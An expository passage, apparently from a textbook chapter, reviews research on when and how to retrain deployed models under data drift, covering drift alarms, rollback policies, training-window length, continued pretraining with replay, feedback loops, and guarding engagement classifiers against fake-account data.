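An alarm can also take account of how much the team has recently spent. Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues (2025), in *RCCDA*, raise the bar for an update after each one and let it fall again over time. The system keeps a running debt Q, which starts at zero and changes at each step according to

Q ← max(0, Q + λπ − b).

Here λ is the cost of an update, π is 1 if the system updates and 0 if not, and b is the average amount it may spend per step. It updates when

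V × estimated gain > λQ + ½λ² − bλ,

where V sets how much weight accuracy gets relative to cost. The estimated gain is larger when the model's current loss is far above its lowest loss so far, or has just risen.

If an update uses 1 unit and the budget is 0.1 units per step, the right-hand side is Q + 0.4. An update raises the debt Q from 0 to 0.9, which raises the right-hand side from 0.4 to 1.3. The right-hand side then falls by 0.1 per step and returns to 0.4 after nine steps. During that time, a small false alarm is unlikely to trigger a second update, but a large jump in the loss still can.

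Piaseczny and colleagues simulated drift by replacing images in one style with images in another, such as photos with sketches. They compared the method, which was allowed to update in 10% of steps, with a fixed schedule of one update every ten steps. The table gives average accuracy on two image collections.

| Type of change | Objects and animals: budgeted alarm | Objects and animals: schedule | Digits: budgeted alarm | Digits: schedule |
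|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts at set times | 72.8% | 65.1% | 77.6% | 69.8% |
| Spikes at random times | 73.0% | 55.3% | 74.3% | 68.1% |
| One slow change and return | 72.0% | 65.5% | 74.6% | 72.7% |
| Repeated slow changes | 67.0% | 61.0% | 65.0% | 63.5% |

The budgeted alarm did better in every case. On the digits, its lead was 6 to 8 points for sudden changes but less than 2 for slow ones, where the timing of an update matters less. The standard deviations were mostly between 4 and 11 points, so the smallest leads could be due to chance. In the tests, labels arrived immediately and updates took effect at once. Each update was a short round of further training rather than a complete retraining.

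### Alerting a person or restoring the old model

Retraining can make a model worse, for example when a broken data feed causes the alarm. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a system that can alert a person or go back to the previous model instead of retraining.

The system retrains the model only if a detector has reported a change, at least 70% of the labels in the training window have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If the detector has reported a change but either of the other two conditions is not met, the system alerts a person and keeps the current model.

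A new model first handles a fifth of the traffic, and then all of it while the old model is kept as a backup. The system restores the old model if the new one does clearly worse, if the new one does worse than always guessing the most common label, or if the incoming data looks corrupt.

Sadeghian and colleagues compared this system with simpler policies on 13 data streams, where labels arrived 800 examples late. They scored each policy by its number of correct predictions minus penalties for its actions. When retraining was penalized as much as one wrong prediction, a simple policy had the highest score on every stream. A schedule that retrained every 2,700 examples did better than an ADWIN alarm on seven streams and worse on the other six.

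When retraining cost as much as 200 errors, the alarm ranked better than the schedule, with an average rank among six policies of 3.15 against 4.00. When retraining cost as much as one error, the schedule ranked better, at 1.77 against 2.15. Neither difference is statistically significant.

The more cautious system beat all three of the alternatives (the schedule, the simple alarm and no retraining) on only four streams, and only when one retraining was counted as equal to a number of errors within a certain range. On the forest-type data, that range was about 146 to 1,706 errors. On the five streams with artificial changes, the more cautious system retrained before the change only an eighth to a third as often as the simple alarm did.

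When retraining took few resources, removing the system's trial period, and with it the ability to return to the previous model, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. The trial had rejected many new models that would have helped. Waiting for labels and completing both trial stages also took at least 6,390 examples from the start of a change, so on some streams the next change came before the system had finished responding.

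Being able to restore an old model did not prevent losses on the stream designed to test that ability, where the data was subtly corrupted. The system restored an old model after the corruption began in 22 of 30 runs, but still scored about 25,800 points below the simple alarm over the stream's 539,383 examples. This is probably in part because it trained new models on as few as 1,890 labeled examples, while the simpler policies used 2,700.

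### Trending hashtags as an alarm

On a social network, an alarm can monitor the hashtags people use. *Dynamic Hashtag Recommendation in Social Media with Trend Shift Detection and Adaptation* (Cantini, Marozzo and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach in H-ADAPTS, a system that suggests hashtags for new posts.

Each day, the system compares the ten most used hashtags with a stored list of ten. It uses a form of Jaccard distance that gives more weight to the top of the list. The first hashtag scores 10, the second 9, and so on down to 1. The system adds up the lower of the two scores for each hashtag that appears on both lists, divides the sum by 55 (the total for one list), and subtracts the result from 1 to get the distance. If the distance is at least 0.9, the system retrains the model and stores the new list.

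The stored list stays the same until the next alarm, so small changes can add up. The detector can therefore catch gradual drift that it might miss if it compared only neighboring periods.

Retraining refreshes the features as well as the predictor. The system trains new hashtag embeddings on the last two weeks of posts and trains a new network to map posts into that embedding space. It then adjusts the language model that processes the posts, using only the last four days of posts.

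Cantini and colleagues tested the system on two collections of Twitter posts. They trained it on the first two weeks of each collection and then ran it on the rest.

| Subject and period in 2020 | Posts | Alarm | What people were discussing |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, August–September | 685,284 | September 10 | A recording in which Donald Trump admitted playing down the virus |
| | | September 24 | A UN event with a message from the band BTS |
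| US election, September–October | 523,149 | September 30 | The first presidential debate |
| | | October 4 | Trump's positive COVID-19 test |

At each alarm, the new list shared only one hashtag with the list it replaced. The alarms about the recording and the debate came one day after those events. On the COVID-19 posts, the system recovered 90% of the hashtags that users had chosen, averaged over the weeks from the first alarm onward. Adjusting only the translation network on four days of posts gave 80%. Using two weeks of posts for every step also gave 90%, but each round of training took 731 seconds instead of 388.

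Cantini and colleagues argue that retraining on fixed dates causes unnecessary updates and can miss important changes. Their system retrains after an alarm instead, which happened twice in about seven weeks of COVID-19 posts. After the first alarm, a copy without retraining fell increasingly behind. This shows that retraining helped, but not that an alarm is better than a schedule, because none of the competing models in their tests retrained. A weekly schedule would have retrained the model about six times and might have done just as well.

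The alarm may also work less well on a whole platform. Cantini and colleagues selected posts by keywords about one subject, so the top ten stayed fairly stable until a major event. Across all of Twitter in 2016, hashtags stayed among the 50 most used for about 12 hours on average. With a daily top ten and a threshold of 0.9, the alarm might then go off almost every day, which would be much the same as retraining daily.

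### When an alarm beats a schedule

The arguments for alarms and for schedules come from different conditions. H-ADAPTS had an immediate signal, because users type the hashtags themselves, and the changes it detected were large. In Dasari's experiment, the alarms had to detect smaller changes in noisy errors and could trigger no more than a fixed number of retrainings.

An earlier invented example can show how much these conditions matter. An event occurs every 20 days on average and makes the model $1,000 a day worse until the team retrains it for $100. Retraining every two days costs $100 a day in total, apart from the latency that affects any policy. Suppose an alarm needs D days to detect an event once labels from after it start to arrive, and goes off falsely every F days. Its daily cost is

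(100 + 1,000D)/20 + 100/F = 5 + 50D + 100/F dollars.

| Alarm | Time to detect an event | Time between false alarms | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and reliable | Half a day | 20 days | $35 |
| Fast but noisy | Half a day | 1 day | $130 |
| Slow but reliable | 2 days | 20 days | $110 |

Only the fast and reliable alarm beats the schedule. If retraining cost $1,000 instead of $100, each false alarm and each unnecessary scheduled retraining would be ten times as expensive. A high retraining cost therefore favors a good alarm over the schedule, but not a noisy one.

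Alarms can also work well outside social media. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tested forecasts of how much processing power and memory computers would need. Retraining on an alarm required half as many retrainings as a monthly schedule and gave more accurate forecasts for half of the time series.

A team can also combine a schedule with an alarm. It might retrain every month to catch slow changes, retrain sooner if the alarm goes off, and set a minimum wait between retrainings so that a noisy alarm can't trigger one after another. Dasari suggests testing a schedule with additional alarms, but did not include such a policy in the 3,933 runs.

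## Which data to retrain on

Whether a schedule or an alarm starts the retraining, the team has to choose which examples to use. Training the engagement classifier on only the last few days gives it current data, but so little that it may mistake chance patterns for real ones. The last two years would provide far more data, but much of it concerns hashtags that users have abandoned or now use differently.

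### How long the window should be

Suppose the team trains on the w most recent examples. Random error shrinks as w grows, roughly as a/√w, so four times as many examples halve it. The constant a is larger for more complex models. Drift error grows with w. If the data moves by Δ with each new example, the average example in the window, which is w/2 examples old, is off by about Δw/2. The total is

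error ≈ a/√w + Δw/2.

The derivative is −a/(2w^(3/2)) + Δ/2. Setting it to zero gives the best length:

w = (a/Δ)^(2/3).

With a = 1 and Δ = 0.000001, the best length is 10,000 examples.

| Examples in the window | Random error | Drift error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0316 | 0.0005 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 0.015 |
| 100,000 | 0.0032 | 0.0500 | 0.053 |

Training on a window a tenth of the best length roughly doubles the error, and training on one ten times the best length more than triples it. If the data drifts eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long, and the error doubles even with that window.

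The formula is a simple version of a result from learning theory, which Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) summarize for yes-or-no classifiers in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*. The random error is at most proportional to √(ν/w), where ν is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of classifiers can fit, so the constant a corresponds to √ν. With the best window, the error is at most proportional to (νΔ)^(1/3), and no method can guarantee a better rate.

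The result assumes that the examples are independent and that the data moves by at most Δ from one example to the next. Neither assumption fits a social network well. Posts about the same event resemble each other, so 10,000 of them carry less information than 10,000 independent ones. Drift also comes in bursts. After a sudden event, the best window may start at the event, even if that leaves few examples. When a holiday returns, examples from the same week last year may be more useful than those from last month.

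In practice, nobody knows Δ. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm avoids having to estimate it:

1. It starts with the most recent example.
2. It compares the current window with one twice as long.
3. If the two differ by no more than chance would explain, it adopts the longer window and repeats step 2.
4. If they differ by more, it stops and keeps the shorter window.

The error bound is within a constant factor of the best possible, but the constant is large. The comparison in step 2 is also hard to compute for many kinds of model. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) applies a similar doubling method to the frequencies of separate items, which could be hashtags. A simpler option for most teams is to train models on several window lengths and compare them on the newest labeled examples.

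### Sliding windows and full history

With a sliding window, the system adds the new examples, drops the oldest ones once the window is full, and retrains on the rest. With full history, it retrains on every example collected so far. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues compared the two for failure prediction. They trained the initial model on the first half of each dataset and retrained it as the second half arrived.

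| Data | Period covered | Effect of the sliding window on AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Backblaze hard disks | 12 months | No difference |
| Alibaba computing jobs | 2 months | About 1% higher |
| Google computing jobs | 29 days | Up to 1.5% lower |

The sliding window used up to 25% less energy because it trained on fewer examples. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suggest that full history helped on the Google data because the model still needed more examples. Even by the end, the full history was less than twice as long as the window, so the comparison tested only a modest difference in length.

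A longer window can also delay recovery after a sudden change. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) compared windows of 100 to 2,000 examples. After the change, the model with the longest window adapted more slowly than the one with the shortest, but ended up more accurate. The proposed system therefore combines models with different window lengths.

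Old data usually keeps some value. In *Time and the Value of Data* (2022), Valavi, Hestness and colleagues trained a version of the language model GPT-2 on Reddit posts from different months and tested how well it predicted the next word. After about seven years, 100 megabytes of text was as useful for training as 50 megabytes of current text.

However, Valavi and colleagues proved that even unlimited outdated data can be worth only a limited amount of current data. Suppose the team has unlimited data from 100,000 examples ago. In the window formula, the random error disappears, but a drift error of 100,000 × 0.000001 = 0.1 remains. A hundred current examples would give the same error, since 1/√100 = 0.1. Adding the old data to a good recent dataset can therefore make the model worse.

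With a sliding window, each retraining repeats most of the work of the last one. *Unlearning-based sliding window for continual learning under concept drift* (2026) instead proposes removing the influence of the oldest block of data from the existing model and then training it on the newest block.

### Weighting examples by age

A system can gradually reduce the influence of examples as they age instead of dropping them at a fixed age. A common choice is to assign a weight of e^(−λi) to the example i places back from the newest.

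In the simple model above, this weighting is no better than a sliding window. The weighted data has about the same random error as a window of 2/λ examples, and both have an average age of 1/λ. With a = 1 and Δ = 0.000001, the lowest error is 0.015 with either method.

Weighting can do better when some examples go out of date faster than others. A post about a football match may be useless within days, while a recipe stays relevant for years. Jain and Shenoy (2022), in *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning*, gave each example x its own rate of decay. Its weight at age s is

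g₁(x)e^(−a₁s) + g₂(x)e^(−a₂s) + …

The rates a₁, a₂ and so on are fixed and range from fast to slow. A small neural network takes the example as input and sets how much of each rate to use. It learns by finding weights that make the main model more accurate on data from just after the training period.

Jain and Shenoy tested the method on 39 million photos from 2004 to 2014. The task was to identify which of 712 regions each photo came from. They trained on about four and a half years of photos, used the next six months to set the weights, and tested on the five years after that. The table shows accuracy in percent.

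| Year of the test period | Equal weights | Best competing method | Weights based on age and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.9 | 47.2 | 49.1 |
| 3 | 44.1 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| 5 | 41.0 | 43.3 | 47.2 |

Between the first and fifth years, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with equal weights and by 1.9 with the new method. The model with equal weights did not use the extra six months of photos, which explains some of the difference. The best competing method also used later data to choose its training examples, so the new method's lead of 1.9 to 3.9 points over it is a fairer measure. Using one rate of decay for all photos worked better than equal weights, a mixture of rates worked better still, and choosing the mixture for each photo worked best. The new method took 1.2 to 1.5 times as long per pass through the data.

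### Selecting trending posts

When people have to label the examples by hand, a team can save money by choosing the most informative ones. Chen, Neves and Solorio (2021), in *Mitigating Temporal-Drift*, chose tweets containing phrases that were becoming popular. Their models had to find the names of people, places and organizations. The score of a phrase n is

score(n) = (recent frequency − past frequency) / (past frequency + k),

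where k = 0.1 prevents division by zero. If the frequencies are counts, a phrase with 30 recent uses and no past ones scores 300. A phrase that went from 250 uses to 300 scores only 0.2. A tweet's score is the sum of the scores of its two-word phrases, leaving out very common words.

Chen and colleagues used 2,000 tweets from each year from 2014 to 2019, training on the first five years and testing on 2019. In their experiments, adding the highest-scoring tweets always worked better than adding the same number of random ones, and the advantage was greatest when they added only a few tweets. The table shows F1 scores after training on 1,000 tweets.

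| Model | Random tweets | Trending tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Older neural network (BiLSTM) | 53.1 | 58.8 |
| BERT | 67.3 | 70.0 |
| BERTweet | 62.7 | 67.9 |

Newness may not be the main reason for these gains. The trending tweets contained 1,214 names and the random ones only 684, so the models had 77% more names to learn from. Adding up the phrase scores also favors longer tweets. Comparing trending tweets with random tweets that contained equally many names would have separated these effects.

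On a social network, where users supply the labels, the method would reduce computation but not labeling work. But trending posts may have an unusually high engagement rate, and a classifier trained mostly on them would overestimate engagement with ordinary posts. The team would have to correct for this, for example by giving the other posts more weight.

### Updating a language model without forgetting

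Retraining a large language model from scratch costs so much that companies often continue training the existing model on new text, which is called continued pretraining. This gives the model new knowledge but doesn't remove the need for new labels, as Ushio and Camacho-Collados found on their Twitter tasks.

Continued pretraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting. The same weights hold old and new knowledge, so adjusting them to fit new text can damage what the model already knew. Replay reduces the damage by mixing some of the old text into the new. If an adjustment makes the model worse on the old text, the loss on that text rises, and training then adjusts the weights to lower it.

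In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested this on 114 monthly collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then updated it with about 2.9 billion tokens from each later month. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, one about every two years.

The table shows how much each method's average loss exceeded that of the last of these seven models, which had data from all the months. Each figure is an average over all the versions that the method produced.

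| Method | Months before the latest update | Month of the latest update | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Half new text, half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Same amount from every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Half replay, with smaller weight changes over time | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| New model from scratch about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

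Replay prevented almost all of the forgetting. However, the model trained only on new text did best on later months, which matter most for a deployed model. Replay therefore mainly preserves old knowledge and does little to slow staleness. Giving every month an equal share of each update worked worst for later months, because by the end less than 1% of each update was new text.

The effect of replay also depended on the subject. With half the text replayed, loss in the month of the update improved from 0.030 to −0.008 on a mathematics question site, but worsened from 0.045 to 0.065 on the programming site Stack Overflow. It also worsened on the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016. Pages from before then contain nothing about PyTorch, so replaying them leaves less room for newer pages.

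Li and colleagues report that the best combination of methods for updating an existing model matched repeated retraining from scratch on general web text, with 2.6 times less computing. The updated model used 440 billion tokens in all, while the seven models trained from scratch used 1.16 trillion. The last of the seven used only 220 billion, so updating saves computing for a company that keeps a model current for years, but not for one that needs a single new model. Retraining did slightly better on 22 general tasks, with an average score of 50.6 compared with 50.1 for the best updated model.

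### How much to replay

Replaying a fixed share of old text during an update can waste training on text the model still predicts well. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets the share automatically. For each piece of old text, the system calculates how much the model's loss has risen since the update began. For each piece of new text, it calculates how much higher the model's loss is than that of a model already fully trained on such text. It then trains the model on the pieces with the largest differences, whether old or new. At the start, the loss on old text has not yet risen, so the system chooses mostly new text.

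When Thede and colleagues used the method to adapt a 12-billion-parameter model to legal text, its loss on general text rose by 0.071, compared with 0.125 for a fixed replay share of 10%. Both versions learned the legal text equally well. The method requires more computation, because engineers first have to train the reference model on the new text and the system has to score about twice as many examples as it uses. The experiments varied the subject or language of the text but not its date. *When to Review* (2026) proposes a similar idea based on spaced repetition, the technique behind many flashcard apps, in which old examples that are difficult for the model return sooner.

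Sometimes the old text is gone, for example because users have deleted their posts. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a very small model learned four tasks with three-digit numbers one after another, including addition and sorting. Replaying examples that the model itself had generated completely prevented forgetting. The paper reports that generated text could also replace real pretraining data in a more realistic test.

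Web data can provide replay without anyone planning it. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) updated six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on educational web pages collected after each model's original data cutoff. Only 30–40% of the web addresses in these collections were new. The rest had been visited before, and many of those pages existed before the cutoff.

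The researchers then asked the models questions about daily news. Average F1 rose by 0.043 on events after the cutoff and by 0.027 on earlier events. Each model's average score on 13 general tasks stayed within 0.01 of its original score. However, the models also got many questions wrong that they had previously answered correctly. The table shows the percentage of questions about events after the cutoff that each model newly got right or newly got wrong.

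| Model | True/false: gained | True/false: lost | Multiple choice: gained | Multiple choice: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 25.3 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 6.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20.6 | 15.6 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| OLMo2-1B | 21.5 | 16.7 | 11.3 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.1 | 13.2 | 8.8 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 14.2 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

Across 191 results from different models and settings, every ten additional correct answers came with about six additional losses of previously correct ones. Some of these changes probably reflect guessing rather than facts learned or forgotten, especially on true/false questions, where a guess is right half the time. Öncel and colleagues tried several learning rates for each model and reported the best, so the reported gains are somewhat larger than a team could expect from a single attempt.

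Text quality mattered more than quantity. A carefully filtered set of 6 billion tokens worked as well as a broader set of 40 billion for two of the three models, and almost as well for the third. Performance stopped improving after about a third of the training, so short updates may be enough.

### Predicting the next model

If a model's weights changed steadily in the past, a team might try to predict their next values instead of waiting for new data. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested this idea. If θ(t) is the model's weights at time t, the simplest prediction is

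θ(t) + α[θ(t) − θ(t−1)],

where α is the size of the step. A weight that rose from 0.2 in May to 0.3 in June would become 0.4 in July if α is 1.

Weights from separate training runs are hard to compare, for much the same reason as embeddings with rotated coordinates. Madaan and colleagues therefore started each model from the previous one's weights. They also tried averaging the weights of past models and shrinking all the newest model's weights by the same factor. The tasks included predicting and summarizing news text, sorting scientific papers and identifying land use in satellite images.

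No method consistently beat using the most recent model. Predicting the weights usually did worse. Shrinking the weights helped on the two tasks with news text but not on the image and classification tasks. When Madaan and colleagues used future data to find the best value of α for news summaries, that value varied over time and was sometimes negative, which means the best step was backward.

The paper concludes that such predictions need reliable assumptions about how the data will change. Its experiments used only simple prediction formulas and models with at most 770 million parameters, so such predictions might still work where the data changes in regular ways, as with the seasons. For a platform where new topics appear without warning, recent data is a safer choice.

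### When the model shapes its own data

Fresh data can also be misleading, because the deployed model influences it. Suppose users would engage with 12% of posts that use a new hashtag, but a few unrepresentative examples lead the classifier to estimate 3%. The feed then ranks these posts low, few people see them, and the next training set contains little evidence to correct the mistake. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes this feedback loop, in which the system's choices affect what users do and therefore what the next model learns.

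*A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) calls the resulting distortion exposure bias and notes that it gives popular items an excessive advantage. The loop can also change who uses the platform. In a case study in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), users stayed if the system made a favorable decision about them, and new users replaced those who left. One of the two groups ended up as only 8.9% of users, though this figure depends on the case study's assumptions and is not an estimate for any real platform.

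The main safeguard is exploration, showing some posts that the model would not have chosen. The system records each post's probability p of being shown and weights the resulting example by 1/p. A post with a 2% chance of being shown therefore counts 50 times, to represent similar posts that nobody saw. Very large weights make the results noisy, and exploration reduces engagement somewhat. The randomly shown posts are also useful for testing, because a test using only posts the old model chose can favor that model.

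Choice models offer another correction by accounting for which posts appeared together, so a post doesn't seem unpopular just because it was next to a very popular one. The proof that they remove this bias assumes that the model correctly describes how users choose.

### Planted examples

Malware developers already test their programs against detectors. Frequent retraining gives attackers another way to manipulate a classifier, because they can add misleading examples to its future training data, for instance by using fake accounts to like certain posts.

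Recent data is especially vulnerable to fake engagement because new items have few genuine examples. Suppose users have seen posts with a new hashtag 1,000 times and engaged 50 times, a rate of 5%. If fake accounts add 100 views, all with likes, the rate rises to 13.6%. If the hashtag had 100,000 views at the same original rate, it would rise only to 5.1%. A short training window makes the distortion worse, and so does selecting trending posts, since coordinated accounts can make a phrase look popular.

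A platform can limit how much data any account or group of related accounts contributes, and can wait before using data from new accounts. It can also test each new model on trusted examples before deploying it. If engineers keep dated copies of the training data, they can remove any planted examples they discover and retrain. Sadeghian and colleagues found that restoring an old model was not enough by itself when subtly corrupted data entered their test.

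### Text written by other models

New web text also contains more AI-written material. Thomas and colleagues found that AI-detector scores rose after November 2022, as did the use of four phrases associated with language models, including "delve" and "rich tapestry". Detectors make mistakes and people use these phrases too, so the results are better evidence of the trend than of the exact share of AI-written text.

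A model trained on AI-written text can pick up another model's errors, and repeated copying may reduce the variety of its writing. But a model's own output worked well as replay, where the aim was to preserve what the model already knew. AI-written text is a poor source of news unless the model that wrote it had access to new information. Still, Öncel and colleagues' models gained knowledge from filtered pages collected in 2024 and 2025, so the AI-written text in those pages did not prevent useful updates.

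To limit the risk from AI-written training text, a team can record where and when it obtained each document, prefer sources with known authors, and use text from before late 2022 for replay. It can also test each update on new text known to be written by people. Filtering with an AI-text detector alone would remove some human writing and miss some AI writing.

The engagement classifier, however, has to score AI-written posts, so removing them from its training data would create a new mismatch with the posts in the feed. The team should keep these posts but check that the likes and replies used as labels come from people.
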